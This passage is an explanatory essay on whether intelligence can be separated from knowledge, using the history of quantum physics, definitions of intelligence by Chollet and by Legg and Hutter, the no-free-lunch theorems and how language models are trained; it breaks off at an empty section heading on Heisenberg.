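# Can intelligence be separated from knowledge? The example of quantum physics across history

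## The question and the terms it needs

Quantum physics is the theory of matter and light at the scale of atoms. Physicists worked out its main ideas between 1900 and the late 1920s, and universities now teach them to undergraduates. Nobody knew any of it in 1700, and even the most gifted person alive then could not have followed a modern lecture on the subject. Yet few people would call Isaac Newton less intelligent than a second-year physics student just because the student knows things Newton did not. That judgment treats intelligence as distinct from knowledge. Psychologists and philosophers have long asked how far the two can be separated, and the question is now a practical one for people who build and test AI systems.

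Knowledge means the facts, concepts and methods that a person or system has acquired and can use. Intelligence means the capacity to solve new problems and acquire new knowledge. A concept, such as "debt", "triangle" or "energy quantum", is a way of grouping or representing things that one can use in many judgements. The boiling point of water, by contrast, is a fact, which one states using concepts. Researchers have proposed stricter definitions of intelligence, but they disagree, partly because whether a problem is new depends on what the solver already knows.

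### Four people and a hot oven

An iron bar glows red as it heats, then orange, then nearly white. Light is a vibration, and its colour depends on its frequency, the number of vibrations per second. Red light has a low frequency, violet a higher one, and ultraviolet, which the eye cannot see, a higher one still. A short argument leads to the absurd result that any hot body should give off ultraviolet light without limit. Picture the light inside a closed, hot oven as a set of separate vibrations, or modes, like the notes that a guitar string can sound. The number of modes in each band of frequency grows as the square of the frequency. Nineteenth-century physicists also had a theorem, equipartition, under which every one of these modes has the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k a fixed constant. Multiplying the two gives the energy in the oven per unit of volume and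 of frequency ν:

u(ν, T) = (8πν²/c³) × kT

Here c is the speed of light. The result grows without limit as ν increases, so the calculated total energy in the oven is infinite.

The quantum answer changes one assumption. A mode of frequency ν can hold energy only in whole packets, or quanta, each of size hν, where h is a very small number called Planck's constant. At low frequencies the packets are so small that the restriction hardly matters, but at high frequencies one packet is far larger than the energy that heat usually supplies, so the mode stays empty nearly all the time. A mode's average energy falls from kT to hν/(e^(hν/kT) − 1). For iron at 1,500 kelvin, a mode of infrared light with a wavelength of a hundredth of a millimetre still has about 60% of its equipartition energy, while an ultraviolet mode with a wavelength of 300 nanometres has less than a trillionth.

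Suppose someone asks Archimedes, Newton, a physicist in 1899 and a student in 2026 why the oven does not fill with ultraviolet light.

Archimedes, in the third century BC, lacks nearly everything he would need, though he has more of the mathematics than one might guess. In his treatise on the parabola he showed that the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 and so on adds up to 4/3, and the textbook derivation of the average energy above uses a series of the same type. But he has no algebraic notation, no temperature scale and no concept of energy as a quantity. He also doesn't know about ultraviolet light, which Johann Ritter found in 1801, a year after William Herschel detected infrared, according to Cool Cosmos' *The Ritter Experiment*.

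Newton does not know of ultraviolet either, but he has calculus and comes close to the right picture of a glowing body. In the Queries at the end of his *Opticks* (1718 text, online at The Newton Project), he asks of the light from hot bodies, "is not this Emission perform'd by the vibrating Motions of their parts?" He also asks whether black bodies take up heat from light more readily than others, and whether violet rays make the shortest vibrations. He mostly lacks experimental data, specifically measurements of how much energy a hot body radiates at each frequency. He also has no statistical theory of heat, and so no equipartition theorem from which to derive the absurdity.

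The physicist of 1899 would find the question odd. Wilhelm Wien had published a formula three years earlier, which in modern notation is u = (8πhν³/c³) × e^(−hν/kT). It fitted the measurements very well, and its energy falls quickly at high frequency, so there was no runaway ultraviolet energy to explain. *The Ultraviolet myth* (Bomark and Renstrøm, 2024) dates the phrase "ultraviolet catastrophe" to 1911, and the first claim that classical physics could not yield the right law to Einstein in 1905. The physicist already had reason to distrust equipartition, since it gave the wrong heat capacities for gases. According to *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud* (Montambaux, 2026), the measurements confirming that Wien's formula fails at low frequencies came only around the summer of 1900. So the physicist had the mathematics and most of the data, but lacked the concept of a quantum and any strong reason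 to look for one.

A student in 2026 lacks only a teacher, and *High schoolers excel at Oxford quantum course using pictorial mathematics* (2025) describes an experiment on how much a teacher can supply. The researchers drew 54 British school students at random from 734 volunteers and taught them quantum theory through diagrams, without requiring advanced mathematics first. On an assessment made up of graduate-level exam questions, 82% passed and 48% earned a distinction. The students did not need Newton's intelligence to do this. But volunteers are probably keener than average, and some of the researchers work for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, so the figures should not be taken as what any classroom would achieve.

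### What a student of quantum physics has to accept

The easiest of the new ideas is that energy comes in packets. Two others are further from everyday experience: states can combine, and the theory gives outcomes only as probabilities. *PHYS771 Lecture 9*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, introduces both as a change to the rules of probability, with almost no physics.

Two numbers describe what an observer expects of a coin hidden under a cup: the probability of heads and the probability of tails. Neither is negative, and they add up to 1. A quantum system with two possible outcomes, 0 and 1, also has two numbers, called amplitudes. Amplitudes can be negative (in the full theory they are complex numbers), and their squares add up to 1. The square of each amplitude is the probability of that outcome. With amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8, a measurement gives 0 in 36% of cases and 1 in 64%.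 Even for someone who knows the amplitudes exactly, the theory gives only these probabilities, not the outcome of a particular measurement.

The minus signs have observable effects. A system that is certain to give 0 has amplitudes (1, 0). An operation that turns this pair of numbers through 45 degrees changes them to (1/√2, 1/√2), so a measurement would now give 0 or 1 with equal chance. If the same operation is applied again without measuring in between, the amplitudes become (0, 1) and the system gives 1 every time, whereas tossing a coin a second time would leave the result just as random. The system can reach the outcome 0 by two routes, through 0 or through 1, and their contributions of +1/2 and −1/2 cancel. The two routes to the outcome 1 contribute +1/2 each. Physicists call this interference. It shows that the middle state is a combination of 0 and 1, rather than one of the two that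 the observer happens not to know, because a system already in state 0 or state 1 would give a random result after the second operation.

### Discovering, understanding and using a concept

Archimedes, Newton and the physicist of 1899 would have to discover the quantum without being given the concept, while the student only has to understand it when somebody explains it. Because these are different tasks, Newton's failure at the first and the student's success at the second do not show which of them is more intelligent.

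Even for discovery, it is hard to say whether physicists in 1899 lacked data or intelligence. Aaronson contends that nineteenth-century mathematicians could have invented quantum mechanics without experiments, by asking what probability theory would look like if it allowed negative numbers. Ray Laflamme, a physicist in his audience, objected that none of them did so until experiments forced them to. Aaronson agreed, and concluded that people mostly need experiments because they are not smart enough to do without them. A critic can reply that intelligence alone cannot show which of several consistent theories nature follows. Aaronson partly accepts this, since he claims only that the ancient Greeks could have worked out that evolution and special relativity were possibly true.

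Understanding has degrees, and the first is knowing what a thing is called. *Developing and implementing an Einsteinian science curriculum from Years 3 to 10* (2023) reports trials of a modern physics curriculum for Australian schools. Every pupil in one class of ten-year-olds picked "photons" as the right word for the particles of light. When asked to explain how light can push things, only 23% of students could explain that photons carry momentum. A reasonable test of understanding is therefore whether someone can explain a concept and apply it to a case the lesson did not cover.

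People can also use a concept without understanding it. When Planck brought packets of energy into his calculation in 1900, he regarded them as "a purely formal assumption", as he wrote in a 1931 letter quoted in Physics World's *Max Planck*. Montambaux describes how Planck had already found the constant h in Wien's formula in 1899 and proposed natural units of length, mass and time based on it, before anybody had thought of a quantum.

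This did not end with the pioneers. Computer chips and medical scanners depend on the equations of quantum mechanics, but researchers still disagree about the reality behind them, according to Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*. In 2025, the journal *Nature* surveyed physicists about the wavefunction, the mathematical object that contains the amplitudes. The Debrief reports that 36% took it to represent something real, 47% called it a useful tool for calculation, and 8% thought it reflects only beliefs about what an experiment will show. Only 7% of the physicists *Nature* contacted replied, according to Gizmodo's *After 100 Years of Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can't Agree on Anything*, so the exact shares are uncertain. But hundreds of working physicists evidently calculate with an object whose meaning they dispute.

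### Three claims of separation

"Intelligence is separate from knowledge" can mean at least three things. Separation in definition means that one can say what intelligence is without mentioning any particular knowledge. Separation in measurement means that one can test intelligence without rewarding people for what they happen to know. Separation in construction means that engineers could build a system whose intelligence works without its knowledge, or with most of that knowledge removed.

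A definition of intelligence can be clear even when a test fails to measure it. The legal scholar Tim Wu imagined a traveller from 1914 who questions a woman behind a curtain to judge her intelligence, without knowing that she has a phone. She recites any passage of Shakespeare, does hard sums in seconds and describes distant places as if from the air, so the traveller decides that humanity has become superintelligent. A reply in The New Atlantis objected that Wu's set-up reduces intelligence to calculation and the retrieval of information, and that a few follow-up questions would correct the traveller's impression. Wu and his critic can both tell a clever person from a person with a phone, but the traveller cannot do so with the questions asked.

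People can also measure something before they can define it. Instrument makers sold good thermometers long before physicists could define temperature. Psychologists have long given separate tests for what they call fluid intelligence (reasoning on new problems) and crystallized intelligence (using learned knowledge), while arguing over what intelligence is.

Even if intelligence can be defined and measured separately from knowledge, it may not be possible to build a system that has intelligence without knowledge. An engineer can define an engine's efficiency without reference to how much fuel is in the tank, and can measure it on a test bench, but the engine still will not run without fuel. Reasoning might need knowledge in the same way. Conversely, someone might build a system that reasons well with very little knowledge but be unable to prove it, because an examiner could never rule out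 that the system had seen the answers before.

### How a language model comes to know things

Language models matter to this question because researchers can choose what a model learns from, whereas nobody can bring Newton to a modern lecture and test what he learns.

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its builders start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set at random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network processes an enormous collection of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. The penalty is usually −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token, so it is about 0.7 if p was one half and about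 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. The algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. After trillions of predictions, the network produces fluent text and answers many questions correctly, since learning that Paris is the capital of France helps it predict sentences containing that fact. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and to work through problems in steps.

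A language model stores what it retains from training in its parameters. The ordinary design has no separate table of facts to look up or delete, and no part labelled for reasoning. The model uses the same parameters for French geography, English grammar and long division, so it is difficult to build one that keeps intelligence separate from knowledge.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which no text entered its training data. Researchers would call a model with a cutoff at the end of 1899 a vintage language model. It would be something like the third of the four people, provided that its training data hadn't accidentally included later text. Including such text is one form of contamination, which occurs when training data contains answers or later knowledge that testers assume the model lacks.

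A model can also use text that was not in its training data. A user can put a document in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers, and the model can draw on that document without any change to its parameters. Web search works in much the same way, because the results enter as more text. An experimenter can therefore use the prompt to teach a model with an old cutoff, which allows the same model to attempt both discovery and understanding. The experimenter can ask it to find the quantum unaided, or can put a lesson on quanta in the prompt and ask it to solve a problem that the lesson does not cover.

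### Concepts that people could not pass on

Exceptional people took years to find the quantum, and teenagers can now learn about it in a course. A second question is whether every concept can be taught this way once it has been found. A capable system might come to rely on a machine concept, a regularity that it represents and uses whether or not people have a word for it. If only the word were missing, people could coin one, as they did for ultraviolet. The harder case is a concept that people could not communicate to each other at all, by words, diagrams, equations or years of practice together. Perhaps it would have too many parts for a person to keep in mind, or an adequate explanation would take longer than a lifetime.

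That condition is stronger than it may seem. A machine that fails to get an idea across to a physicist may only be bad at explaining it, and a physicist who did grasp the idea might easily explain it to a colleague. People might also go on using the system's results without having the concept behind them, much as Planck used his packets of energy.

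## Definitions of intelligence that try to leave knowledge out

The student of 2026 would beat Newton on any exam in quantum physics, so a definition of intelligence based on exam results would rank the student higher. Some early definitions had this fault because they explicitly included knowledge. In 1921 the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who collected many definitions of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), asked whether a library would then be intelligent. Another psychologist, Herbert Woodrow, left out the knowledge already possessed and called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity". Most attempts to leave knowledge out follow Woodrow, but his phrase is hard to make exact.

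### Efficiency at learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task shows little about a machine's intelligence, because its developers can supply the skill themselves. They can write the answers in by hand, or provide training data that covers nearly every situation. Given unlimited data, a table that matches each new moment in a video game to the most similar stored moment could play any video game well, but it would be no better prepared for anything else. Skill tells us more about a person's intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess. Someone who plays it well must have learned it, and we reasonably infer that they could learn other things too.

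Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system over a chosen set of tasks is

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value we place on solving it. C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations and feedback the system receives in training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a learner that reaches θ half the time scores about half as much as one that always does.

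The remaining terms stand for generalization difficulty (GD), priors (P) and experience (E). Chollet measures all three with algorithmic complexity. The complexity H(s) of a string s is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that prints s when it can consult t for free. If S is the shortest program that solves the task, then:

- P = [H(S) − H(S | starting system)] / H(S). This is the share of the solution that the system already contains before training.
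- E adds up, over all the steps of training, how much each new piece of data would shorten the description of S for the system at that moment, and divides the total by H(S). Repetition costs a fast learner nothing, while for a slow learner the same information counts again each time it comes round.
- GD = H(S | training solution, starting system) / H(S). The training solution is the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training. GD is the share of S still missing when one has both that program and the starting system. (Chollet's prose calls it the share "explained" by them, but his formula gives the share left over.)

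A simple example shows why GD is often above zero. A program learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and the point 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails if the next point, −0.1, is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the answer of the nearest one labels −0.1 correctly.

Suppose two learners, Ada and Ben, get the same score in a quantum physics exam, Ada after 20 practice problems and Ben after 20,000. All the numbers here are invented. Assume that ω and θ are 1, that both learners were certain to reach the exam score, and that GD is 0.5. Both start with a fifth of the solution, so P = 0.2, and each problem offers information that the learner has not yet absorbed, worth 4% of the solution. Ada's experience is 20 × 0.04 = 0.8, so her intelligence score is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. Ben's experience is 800, because he keeps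 failing to absorb what he reads, so his intelligence score is 0.5 / 800.2, or about 0.0006. By this measure, Ada is about 800 times as intelligent as Ben on this task, although their exam results are identical.

Suppose instead that Ada had already taken a similar course and began with 95% of the solution. She again does 20 problems, which supply the missing 5%, so P + E is still 1. But GD can now be at most 0.05, because only 5% was missing, and her score falls to a tenth of what it was. The definition therefore removes most of the credit that the student of 2026 would get for having gone to school.

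No program can compute H for every string, so nobody can calculate these scores for a real person or machine. Chollet recommends comparing only learners with similar priors that reach the same level of skill, and measuring how much experience each one needed. His own benchmark, ARC, consists of puzzles on coloured grids that assume only the ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that some developmental psychologists consider innate. He still writes that "any test of intelligence is going to involve prior knowledge", and he does not claim that his definition is the only true one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skill, but accepts that such efficiency is one way intelligence shows itself.

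### Success in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that did not depend on human tasks at all. They began from the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and made the range as wide as they could: every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, with the total reward never above 1. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

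Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers all environments μ, V is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and the machine can do nothing else.

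The weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *Universal Intelligence* illustrates the rule with the standard test question of what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58 for k = 5. The data don't rule out 58, but we choose 10 because we have a prior expectation that the world is simple.

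How simple an environment is depends on the language used to describe it. K is the length of a program for a particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Changing the machine changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, but even ten bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents can depend on the machine, and expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

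*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. AIXI is a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. An environment can be designed to give no reward ever again if an agent starts with the same action as AIXI, and full reward if it starts with any other. A new reference machine can then make this environment so easy to describe that it carries 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine, the original AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. With a related construction, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

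Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, which is a reason not to choose them, but they also report that nobody has found a satisfactory test of which machines are natural. A test that requires a short program to translate between a candidate and some standard machine still leaves the standard machine to be chosen. The reference machine therefore works as a prior about which environments an agent is likely to meet, and someone has to supply it. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) shows how much this prior matters. The score depends almost completely on environments that take 100 bits or fewer to describe, though almost all environments take more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

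More fundamentally, universal intelligence includes knowledge because it measures how well an agent performs, whatever the source of the performance. Legg and Hutter accept that an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would count as highly intelligent if it did well enough. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can come close to AIXI's score by memorizing what AIXI would do for the first several steps. Under Chollet's definition, such a table is nearly all prior knowledge and hardly intelligent. His definition is therefore a much better candidate for separating intelligence from knowledge, although it too needs someone to choose the tasks and their values.

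### Why learning needs assumptions

In the 1990s, the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that a learner cannot do without priors altogether.

Each of eight colours of light, numbered in order of frequency, either knocks electrons out of a certain metal or does not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns. An experimenter tests six colours and finds that 1, 2 and 4 do not release electrons while 5, 7 and 8 do. Colours 3 and 6 remain untested, which leaves four possible patterns. The table shows the number of correct answers for two learners, one who follows the apparent trend and one who guesses against it.

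| Truth for colours 3 and 6 | Learner guesses "no, yes" | Learner guesses "yes, no" |
|---|---|---|
| no, yes | 2 | 0 |
| no, no | 1 | 1 |
| yes, yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes, no | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Both average one right answer out of two, as does every other way of guessing. The six results fit all four completions equally well, so a learner who treats the four as equally likely can do no better than a coin toss, even with more data about other colours.

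Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applied the same reasoning to scientific method. One scientist tests several rival prediction methods on data set aside for testing and adopts the one that did best, while a second scientist runs the same test and adopts the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible worlds, the second does as well as the first. Almost nobody would follow the second scientist, so almost everybody shares an assumption about the world that, according to Wolpert, is very hard to write down.

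The learner can do far better than chance by assuming that the answer changes at most once as frequency increases. Only 16 of the 256 patterns satisfy this assumption, and only one of those fits the six measurements. In that pattern, colour 3 does not release electrons and colour 6 does. The assumption is general and holds for metals, but it would fail for a thin gas, which absorbs light at a few narrow frequencies and lets the rest through.

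Defenders of general intelligence reply that our world is not a random draw from all possible worlds, so a few broad priors may be enough. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, support this for the related problem of searching for the best option. The no-free-lunch theorem holds for a set of equally likely functions only if shuffling any function's outputs among its inputs always produces another function in the set. They argue that practical problems are unlikely to form such sets. The 16 patterns above don't form one, because shuffling the answers usually produces a pattern with several changes.

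Wolpert would add that an uneven world does not favour every learner. A learner does well only if its assumptions match the problems it meets, and showing that some assumptions match does not reveal which ones do. Evolution may have matched people's assumptions to the problems they meet. Chollet cites studies of puzzles in which people plan a route through a set of points. When there are few points, people find nearly the shortest route. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point. Human reasoning seems to come with a useful bias towards short paths, and it works badly where that bias doesn't apply.

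Quantum physics is a harder case for the reply. Chollet's list of innate expectations includes the expectations that objects move as connected wholes and do not act on each other at a distance. A theory in which contributions from two routes cancel fits badly with these expectations, but people learned it anyway. So innate priors cannot set a fixed limit on what people can understand, though they may well have delayed the discovery of quantum physics. Physicists got past them largely through mathematics and experiment, which people have to learn.

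### Thinking and remembering

Stored knowledge and reasoning can partly replace each other. A child works out 7 × 8 by repeated addition and later just remembers 56. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had a neural network and a search procedure. The network, first trained on records of human games, could suggest a good move immediately, while the search tried out possible continuations before the program chose a move. With a better network, the program needs less search to play equally well.

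In practice, this suggests separating the two in a machine by comparing how well it does when it must answer at once with how well it does given time to think, and attributing the difference to reasoning. Go programs also show why this split changes with training. The later program AlphaZero started with only the rules and played against itself. Its search found better moves than its network suggested, and training then adjusted the network towards those moves, so the program could soon produce without search what had first required it. Each improvement in the network also improved the next round of search. *Intelligence Primer* (2025) asks whether intelligence does more with less or more with more, and leans towards less. AlphaZero began with almost no stored knowledge and ended with a great deal, so the answer may depend on the stage of training.

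Thought and knowledge can only partly replace each other. Newton could not have reasoned his way to the measurements he lacked, and a physicist who had to derive every theorem again before using it would never reach the research problem.

### Whether methods of reasoning are knowledge

People have to learn algebra, even though it is a method rather than a fact like the boiling point of water. They also have to learn the controlled experiment, in which one changes a single factor and holds the others fixed. If Archimedes had learned algebra, he could have solved many new problems, so in the usual sense of the word he would have become more intelligent by acquiring knowledge. The objection to leaving knowledge out is that most of what we admire as reasoning consists of methods like these, and there may be little intelligence left to define without them.

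Chollet offers a partial answer by distinguishing knowledge about the world, which a fair comparison should hold equal, from assumptions about how to learn, which he considers part of intelligence itself and which should not be subtracted. But he concedes in a footnote that the boundary is subjective, because knowledge makes learning easier. The brain's navigation system, for example, could count as either. His formula doesn't draw this boundary. Its term P counts anything in the starting system that shortens the description of the solution, including the system's procedure for learning, so algebra would count as a prior on every task that uses it.

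A better answer is that some capacity to learn must itself be unlearned, or no learning could ever have begun. People also learn algebra at different speeds from the same lessons, and a description of only what they know afterwards omits that difference. But the unlearned capacity is what a newborn has, which is far from what we mean when we call Newton a genius. This answer also gives no reason to treat algebra as part of intelligence and Planck's constant as part of knowledge. The difference is that algebra helps with thousands of problems and the value of the constant with fewer.

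A definition of intelligence can therefore leave out particular facts, but it must state which tasks count and what the learner starts with, including methods. If Ada and Ben both know algebra, it still makes sense to say that Ada learns faster. It makes much less sense to ask how intelligent someone is apart from all assumptions and methods, since the no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner without assumptions would do no better than chance on anything it had not already seen.

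Definitions cannot settle the other two claims. Measuring intelligence separately from knowledge depends on whether testers can match what people or machines start with, since nobody can compute Chollet's P and E directly. The theorems rule out building a reasoning engine with no built-in assumptions, but they allow one with only a few. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has proposed a "cognitive core" of this kind, a model that keeps its problem-solving ability but few stored facts. Experiments would have to show how few assumptions are enough.

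## The historical record: how physicists came to understand quantum physics

At the start of 1900 no physicist had the concept of an energy quantum, and by 1930 universities were teaching quantum mechanics. Many physicists lived through the whole change, including Max Planck, who started it and was 42 in 1900 and 72 in 1930. Their brains can hardly have improved in that time, so if they understood things in 1930 that they could not understand in 1900, the difference was probably what they had learned. The period therefore resembles an experiment in which able people lack a concept and then acquire it.

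### Planck's calculation

The absurd result about the hot oven depends on each mode of light having an average energy of kT. In Ludwig Boltzmann's statistical physics, the probability that a mode has energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), so high energies are possible but rare. If E can take any value from zero upwards, this rule makes the average exactly kT, whatever the mode's frequency.

Suppose instead that E can only be 0, hν, 2hν, 3hν and so on. Writing r for e^(−hν/kT), the relative probabilities of these energies are 1, r, r², r³ and so on, and the average energy is

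hν × (r + 2r² + 3r³ + …) / (1 + r + r² + …) = hν × r/(1 − r) = hν/(e^(hν/kT) − 1)

For a mode with hν = 0.1 kT, e^0.1 is about 1.105, so the average energy is 0.1/0.105, or 0.95 kT. For a mode with hν = 10 kT, e^10 is about 22,026, so the average is 10/22,025, or 0.00045 kT. Only about one such mode in 22,000 holds any energy at a given moment.

The table multiplies these averages by the number of modes, which grows as the square of the frequency. Its last two columns are scaled so that the classical value at hν = kT is 1.

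| hν/kT | Average energy of a mode, classical | Average energy of a mode, quantum | Energy density at that frequency, classical | Energy density at that frequency, quantum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | kT | 0.95 kT | 0.01 | 0.0095 |
| 1 | kT | 0.58 kT | 1 | 0.58 |
| 10 | kT | 0.00045 kT | 100 | 0.045 |
| 20 | kT | 0.00000004 kT | 400 | 0.000016 |

Going from hν = 10 kT to 20 kT quadruples the number of modes but divides their average energy by about 11,000. The total energy is therefore finite, even over infinitely many frequencies. The textbook chapter *Quantization of Charge, Light, and Energy* shows that this total grows as the fourth power of the temperature, which agrees with a law that Josef Stefan found by measurement in 1879.

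Planck found his radiation formula first and looked for a reason afterwards. According to Information Philosopher's *Light*, a self-published history, the experimenter Heinrich Rubens came to dinner on 7 October 1900 with new measurements, which showed that at low frequencies the radiated energy rises in proportion to the temperature. Planck took Wien's formula, which worked at high frequencies, and subtracted 1 from the e^(hν/kT) in its denominator. At high frequencies the 1 is negligible, so the new formula nearly matches Wien's, while at low frequencies it makes the energy proportional to temperature, as Rubens had found. Rubens reported the next morning that the new formula fitted his data very well.

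Planck then spent about two months on a derivation. He imagined the walls of the oven as a collection of N electrical resonators, divided their total energy into P equal elements, and counted the ways to share the elements among the resonators. Two resonators can share three elements in four ways: 3 and 0, 2 and 1, 1 and 2, or 0 and 3. In general there are (N + P − 1)!/((N − 1)! P!) ways, and the logarithm of this number gives the entropy, from which Planck could calculate how energy depends on temperature. The result matches his formula if each element has energy hν.

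Physics Today's *Approaches to studying our history* traces Planck's division into elements to an 1877 paper in which Boltzmann used it as a mathematical device for counting the arrangements of gas molecules. Boltzmann let the elements shrink to nothing at the end of his calculation. If Planck had done the same, h would have disappeared and the average energy would have gone back to kT. He kept the elements at a fixed size because the measurements required it. The first quantum calculation was therefore a known procedure without its last step, and even a gifted physicist who had never studied Boltzmann would have had little chance of finding it.

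### What Planck thought he had done

The textbook derivation requires each mode or resonator to have a whole number of energy packets, but historians disagree about whether Planck meant this. Martin Klein, whose work set the standard account, held that Planck had introduced discrete energies but was struck by "how little emphasis [Planck] gave to this radical idea" (quoted in the lecture slides *Planck, the Quantum, and the Historians*). Thomas Kuhn argued in *Black-Body Theory and the Quantum Discontinuity* (1978) that Planck had not had the idea at all. Darrigol, in *The Historians' Disagreements over the Meaning of Planck's Quantum*, calls Kuhn's thesis "iconoclastic" and traces the present dispute to it.

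The historian of physics David Kaiser (2020) summarizes Kuhn's argument in a lecture at MIT. In Kuhn's account, Planck fixed the total energy at a whole number of elements but let each resonator have any energy. The elements served as bins for counting how many resonators had an energy between 0 and hν, how many between hν and 2hν, and so on. Similarly, a census can record ages in whole years even though people age continuously. In university lectures six years later, Planck still described resonators as exchanging energy continuously. The physicist Michael Nauenberg went through the same papers and concluded that Planck's idea in 1900 was close to the modern one. Kaiser says he does not know whether Kuhn or Nauenberg is right.

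Some evidence favours Klein and Nauenberg. According to *La leggenda del quanto centenario* (2017), Werner Heisenberg reported that Planck told his son he had made a discovery comparable to Newton's. But the story is second-hand, and Planck might have been proud of the formula and the new universal constant, which are achievements on either reading. Planck's lectures seem better evidence because he wrote them to explain the theory. They make it unlikely that he regarded discrete energy as an established fact about nature, though he may have considered the possibility.

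Other physicists noticed even less. *La leggenda del quanto centenario* quotes the historian Armin Hermann, who found that nobody published anything on quantum theory in the five years after 1900. It also quotes Helge Kragh, who writes that physicists quickly accepted Planck's formula but hardly noticed its basis in discrete energy. So for about five years, physicists could use a correct equation without the concept that now explains it.

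### The light quantum and its opponents

Albert Einstein proposed in 1905 that light itself travels in indivisible packets. *The Quasi-History of Early Quantum Theory* points out that he based this on Wien's formula rather than Planck's. He argued by analogy with a gas. If n molecules move independently in a box, the chance of finding them all in the left half is (1/2)^n. Einstein worked out from Wien's formula that the corresponding chance for light of frequency ν and total energy E is, in modern notation, (1/2)^(E/hν), so the light behaves as if it consisted of E/hν independent particles. He called the idea heuristic, meaning that it was useful for thinking about the results but that he did not claim to have proved it.

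He then applied it to the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Philipp Lenard had found that brighter light does not give the individual electrons more energy, although it should if light is a wave. Einstein proposed that one electron absorbs one quantum, so the fastest electrons leave with the energy hν − P, where P is the energy an electron needs to escape the metal. For sodium, P is about 2.3 electronvolts (a unit of energy used for atoms). A quantum of violet light with a wavelength of 400 nanometres carries 3.1 electronvolts, so the fastest electrons leave with 0.8 electronvolts. A quantum of red light at 700 nanometres carries only 1.8 electronvolts, so red light frees no electrons from sodium, however bright it is.

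*Planck, Photon Statistics, and Bose-Einstein Condensation* (2007) recounts that Planck strongly disagreed with Einstein's paper on light quanta but let it appear in the journal whose contents he largely decided. Einstein published the theory of relativity in the same journal in the same year. Planck was among the theory's first supporters and spent most of his research time on it until 1908. General conservatism does not explain why he rejected light quanta, since he could master and promote a radical theory in his late forties.

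Robert Millikan, a physicist in Chicago, spent about a decade testing Einstein's equation. He built what he called a machine shop in a vacuum, where a rotating knife shaved the metal clean before light fell on it. In 1916 he reported that the equation held and that h was 6.57 × 10⁻²⁷ erg-seconds, within 1% of the modern value. But he still called light quanta a "bold, not to say the reckless, hypothesis", according to the physicist and historian Gerald Holton (1999) in *Quantum Milestones, 1916*. In 1912 he had told a scientific meeting that a particle theory of light was "quite unthinkable" to him because he could not reconcile it with interference and diffraction.

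This was a reasonable objection. Two beams of light can interfere to produce darkness, as waves can but ordinary particles cannot. The amplitudes of quantum mechanics can cancel, which resolves the objection, but nobody had them in 1916. Millikan understood Einstein's claim well enough to design an experiment testing one of its consequences, but he refused to believe it because of what he knew about optics. A student who had never heard of interference would have found the light quantum easier to accept.

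Opinion changed in the 1920s. Holton writes that Millikan's experiment persuaded the Nobel committee to give Einstein the prize in 1922. A year later Arthur Compton showed that X-rays bounce off electrons and lose energy as one particle does when it hits another. In 1924 Satyendra Nath Bose derived Planck's formula by treating light entirely as a collection of particles.

In his 1950 autobiography, Millikan wrote that he had thought at the time that his data "proved simply and irrefutably" that light consists of quanta, but his 1916 papers contradict this. People who have learned a concept may find it hard to remember how they thought without it. Millikan's mistake also weakens the evidence about Planck, because the well-known letter in which Planck called his quanta a formal assumption dates from 1931.

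### Heisenberg's multiplication rule

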